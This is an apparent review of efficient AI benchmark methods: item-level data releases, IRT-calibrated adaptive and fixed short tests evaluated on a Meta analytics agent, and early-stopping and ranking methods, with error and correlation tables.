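Publishing every model's answer to every item would help more widely, since most evaluations already produce these data but report only an average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that researchers should release such data routinely, and presents OpenEval, a shared archive of 10.7 million answers from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. But the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so many of the datasets probably have fewer than the 200 models that a two-parameter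 calibration is usually said to need. Publication also makes it easier to train on the items. The paper suggests delaying release or restricting access to limit this, though both slow down the pooling that calibration needs.

### One new dataset and a dozen candidate models

Most machine-learning projects are further from these conditions than any public benchmark. For example, a hospital group might want to choose among 12 models using 5,000 labelled scans it collected itself. Nobody has tested earlier models on these scans, so there is no response matrix and no item bank.

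The team could build a matrix by running all 12 candidates on all the test scans, but it would then already have every candidate's full score, so the adaptive test would save nothing. The difficulties estimated from the matrix would be useful only for a thirteenth model, and their standard errors would be at least 0.64. All 12 candidates would be wrong on about two in five of the scans that lie three units above their average ability.

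The team could train a hundred or more extra classifiers just to calibrate the scans, as the experiments with 128 classifiers showed. But if it has enough compute to train and run models by the hundred, it can also run 12 of them on the whole test set. Calibration would not save the radiologists' time either, because the team has to label every scan in the bank before it can record which models got it right. Borrowing difficulties from a public collection of scans would assume that they hold for other equipment and patients, and the results from translated benchmarks show that such an assumption easily fails.

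A random split doesn't require item difficulties to be calibrated. The team sets aside patients at random, keeping each patient's scans together, and tests every candidate model on the same cases. If running a candidate is expensive, the team can stop early under a rule fixed in advance. If labels are expensive, it can use active testing, which needs no earlier models.

An adaptive test cannot yet replace the random split in such a project. It could become an option if the group keeps testing new models on the same scans for years and saves the result for every scan, but the group would have to use the fixed test for the first few hundred models.

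## A trial on a working product

Most of the evidence so far comes from public benchmarks, where testers compare many models. The analytics agent in She and Lin's trial is a single product with tens of thousands of users a month. Developers at Meta test it whenever they change its language model, prompts or tools. Their benchmark has 519 questions, an automated grader passes or fails each answer, and a full run takes about three hours.

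These conditions suit adaptive testing unusually well. The company had already stored 574 runs from 52 days, so calibration needed no new runs. She and Lin calibrated on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested on the 287 runs from the remaining 24, so the tested systems were slightly later versions of the agent used for calibration. However, the adaptive tests were replays of stored answers, and only a fixed short test went into daily use.

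### Errors and rankings

To build the fixed short test, She and Lin estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model, sorted the questions by difficulty and divided them into equal groups, one for each place in the test. From each group, they took the question nearest the median difficulty. One adaptive test used the Rasch model with a single ability. The other used a two-parameter model with several abilities and chose questions by D-optimality. Both adaptive tests used p-IRT to estimate results on the untested questions. The next table shows the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

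| Questions | Random sample | Fixed short test | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Spearman correlations with the ranking by full score show much the same pattern.

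| Questions | Random sample | Fixed short test | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.835 | 0.883 | 0.697 | 0.908 |
| 100 | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.923 | 0.954 |
| 200 | 0.957 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| 300 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

With 50 questions, the one-ability adaptive test was clearly worse than a random sample. At that length, predictions supply 90% of the estimated score, so a poor IRT model makes the estimate much less accurate. The low rank correlation shows that the error varied between runs. One likely cause is that questions of similar difficulty can require quite different skills, which a single ability cannot represent. With 200 or more questions, predictions made up less of the estimate, and this version had a lower error than both the random sample and the fixed short test.

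The version that models several abilities beat random sampling at every length. By interpolation between the published figures, 100 of its questions did about as well as 180 random questions or 150 from the fixed short test, and 200 did about as well as 330 or 290, respectively. This is some of the best evidence for adaptive testing of AI systems, because the comparison includes a sensible fixed test and the test runs came after the calibration runs.

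It is less clear how much of the gain comes from adaptation. The two adaptive tests differ in how they treat discrimination as well as in the number of abilities, and She and Lin did not try a two-parameter test with one ability. They also scored the random samples by a plain average, without using earlier runs. For another of their fixed short tests, they grouped questions by past results and scored the test with the several-ability model. With 50 questions, its error was 2.77 points and its rank correlation was 0.930, both slightly better than the best adaptive test. From 75 questions on, the adaptive test was more accurate, and at 200 the grouped test was worse than a random sample.

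She and Lin also tried reusing old results. If a question had nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the previous week, they assumed the same result and ran only the other questions. Running about 69% of the questions this way gave an error of 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random sample of about the same size. The rankings were much better than these errors suggest. Counting a question that usually passes as a certain pass probably raises every run's score by a similar amount, which leaves the order mostly intact.

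### Why the team chose a fixed short test

The team deployed fixed short tests of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions and let developers choose the length. With 200 questions, the team accepted an average error of 1.40 points instead of 1.03, a difference of about two questions out of 519.

The company's evaluation system runs many questions in parallel, and an adaptive test would have needed extra software to choose questions and update the ability estimates during each run. With a fixed test, developers also know the workload before they start.

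The third reason was that a fixed set makes a drop in performance easier to diagnose. If the pass rate on a fixed set of 200 questions falls from 80% to 76% after a change to the prompt, a developer can list the questions that used to pass and now fail, and may find that most of them involve dates. After two adaptive tests, the developer can compare only the questions that both versions received, so a lower ability estimate gives little help in finding what got worse.

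A fixed 200-question test never runs the other 319 questions, so it would miss a fault that affects only those. Developers might also gradually tune the agent to the 200 they see. She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark from time to time to compare its pass rate with the estimate, and recalibrating after major changes to the agent.

### Other agents and the limits of one company's data

She and Lin gave the same fixed short tests, without recalibrating them, to five other families of agents that used different tools and models. Over 299 runs, the short tests gave more accurate estimates than random samples did at 11 of 12 test lengths. With 200 questions, the short test's error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random samples and 1.40 for the short test on the original agent. The difficulty order therefore seems to depend partly on the questions and not only on the agent that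 answered them.

The results within each family were more mixed. In one family of 51 runs, the fixed short test of 200 questions had a lower error than random samples (1.67 points against 1.97) but ranked the runs less accurately (a correlation of 0.51 against 0.62). Both correlations are low, presumably because these runs had similar scores. Developers usually compare versions of one agent, so the ranking within a family matters more to them than the much higher correlation across all five families.

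The fixed short test also needed very little calibration data. When She and Lin built it from the 14 runs of a single day, its error with 200 questions was 1.41 points, almost the same as with all 287 runs. Fourteen runs are too few to estimate each question's difficulty precisely, but this test needs only a rough order of difficulty. She and Lin suggest that the agent was already mature and changed little during the study, so a product under heavy development might need more frequent calibration. They did not test how either adaptive test would do with so few runs, or on the other agents.

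All the data come from one company and one benchmark. She and Lin released neither the answers nor their code, so nobody else can check the results or try other methods on the same runs. They also did not measure how often a short test would lead to a wrong decision about a release. By a rough calculation, none of the 200-question tests is reliable when a version is close to the required pass rate. Suppose a version needs 80% and would get 81% on the full benchmark. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the best adaptive test would wrongly put it below 80% about 22% of the time, the fixed short test 28% and a random sample 33%.

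### Serial rounds, different questions and records

An adaptive test can use fewer questions and still take longer. A test that asks 100 questions one at a time will finish before Meta's three-hour full run only if the agent averages less than 1.8 minutes per question, including grading. An agent that searches data and calls several tools may well need more. Choosing questions in batches of 20 would reduce the number of rounds from 100 to five, but each round would last as long as its slowest question. Ling and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report elapsed time separately from the number of questions. The delay matters less to a team that tests many versions at once, since its machines can work on one test while another waits.

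The work that calibration adds also depends on whether the runs have to be made specially. Ling and colleagues add up the work of building a short test, keeping it up to date and running it on each new model. If Meta had made the 287 calibration runs specially, they would have used about 149,000 questions. A 200-question test saves 319 questions each time, so it would take 467 tests to make up for that calibration. A fixed short test built from 14 runs would take 23 tests.

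Adaptive tests are also harder to repeat. If a language model changes one answer on a second attempt, it may get different questions for the rest of the test, whereas the questions on a fixed test stay the same. Grading mistakes are harder to correct too, because a wrong mark may already have influenced which questions the model received. On a fixed test, the tester can just change the mark.

Ling and colleagues call for complete logs of each test's path. For someone else to check the result, the log would have to include the version of the item bank and its parameters, the starting ability, the selection and stopping rules, any random seed, and every question and answer in order. Testers must also record the prompts, grader and agent software.

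### Stopping early without adaptive selection

Early stopping, which runs items in random order until the result is clear enough, avoids several of these problems. She and Lin did not try this on Meta's agent, but others have tested it on public benchmarks.

The method of Arviv and colleagues, which uses a stricter significance threshold to allow for several checks, needed about 15% of the items to estimate a score to within 3 points and about 30% to get within 2. Going from 8,000 items to all 14,400 narrowed the interval only from 2.9 points wide to 2.7. The overall score was an unweighted average of several datasets, and the smallest and most variable ones caused most of the uncertainty, so adding items from the large datasets hardly helped.

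The savings depend on what decision the test informs. Arviv and colleagues simulated a company that replaces its current model only if a new one is at least 2 points better. Testing stopped once the new model had clearly met this condition or was unlikely to, which took 63% of the items on average. In another simulation, a developer dropped models that scored below 60 and measured the rest to within 2 points. This took 30% of the items, compared with 50% when every model had to be measured that precisely.

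When two models are almost equal, a tester can also stop once the gap is clearly smaller than a margin that matters in practice, such as 2 points. This saves many items but yields a tie instead of a ranking. Arviv and colleagues acknowledge that the stopping point can vary between runs, which makes results harder to reproduce unless testers control the random order.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute, suited to tests that ask each question several times. A hierarchical model estimates a success rate for each question and an average for the whole task. The program stops repeating a question once its rate is known precisely enough, and ends the task once the 97% interval for the average is less than 5 points wide. It also ends the task if the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking.

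Pilditch tried the program in nine settings, with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each question. It would have removed 57% to 97% of the attempts, and the shortened results differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average. When answers were scored as right or wrong, it would have removed 59% to 84%, and more attempts were generally needed when scores were near 50% than when they were very high or very low.

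These savings come largely from the ten repeats. Asking every question just once would remove 90% of the attempts, more than the program removed with right-or-wrong scores. The results are therefore little guide to how much a test like Meta's, with one attempt per question, could be shortened. The intervals may also be too narrow, since in a simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

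If a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the program requires the interval to be one-fifth as wide as usual before testing can stop. The stricter rule matters in safety tests, where even one success at a dangerous task may be important. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row.

People who watch a leaderboard while tests are still running also need protection against false differences that arise from repeated checks. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times. Ordinary methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly declared a difference at some point in 30% to 51% of the simulations. The method of Arviv and colleagues corrects for repeated checks but not for comparing many pairs of models.

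Khosravi and Huo's method corrects for both. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets a fixed share of the current total on model A beating model B on the next item. The total grows when only A is right, shrinks when only B is right and stays the same otherwise. If A is no better than B, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often anyone checks it. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that A is better.

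The same calculation shows why it takes so many items to separate close models. Suppose A alone is right on 12% of items and B alone on 9%, a gap of 3 points. Even with the best stake, the gambler typically needs about 1,400 items to reach 20 units. With a gap of 10 points and the same share of differing answers, about 120 items are enough. Ranking 20 models at once takes more evidence, because there are 380 possible claims that one model is better than another. A simple correction for this raises the target from 20 units to 7,600, and the 3-point gap then takes about 4,200 items. On a benchmark of fixed size, evidence builds up faster towards the end, because few unseen items remain that could change the result.

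All the models answer the items in the same recorded random order, and the tester can drop a model as soon as its place is clear enough. Two models that stop at different points have still both answered every item up to the earlier stop, which keeps the advantage of paired comparison and lets developers see which answers changed.

Identifying the top three of 395 language models on MMLU, using stored results, took only 6.2% of the full evaluation because most models were far below the top. Identifying the top three among just the 20 best models took 31%. Ranking all 20 was much harder. Halfway through each benchmark, the method had settled the order of 50% of the pairs on MMLU, 2% on WinoGrande and none on ARC Challenge.
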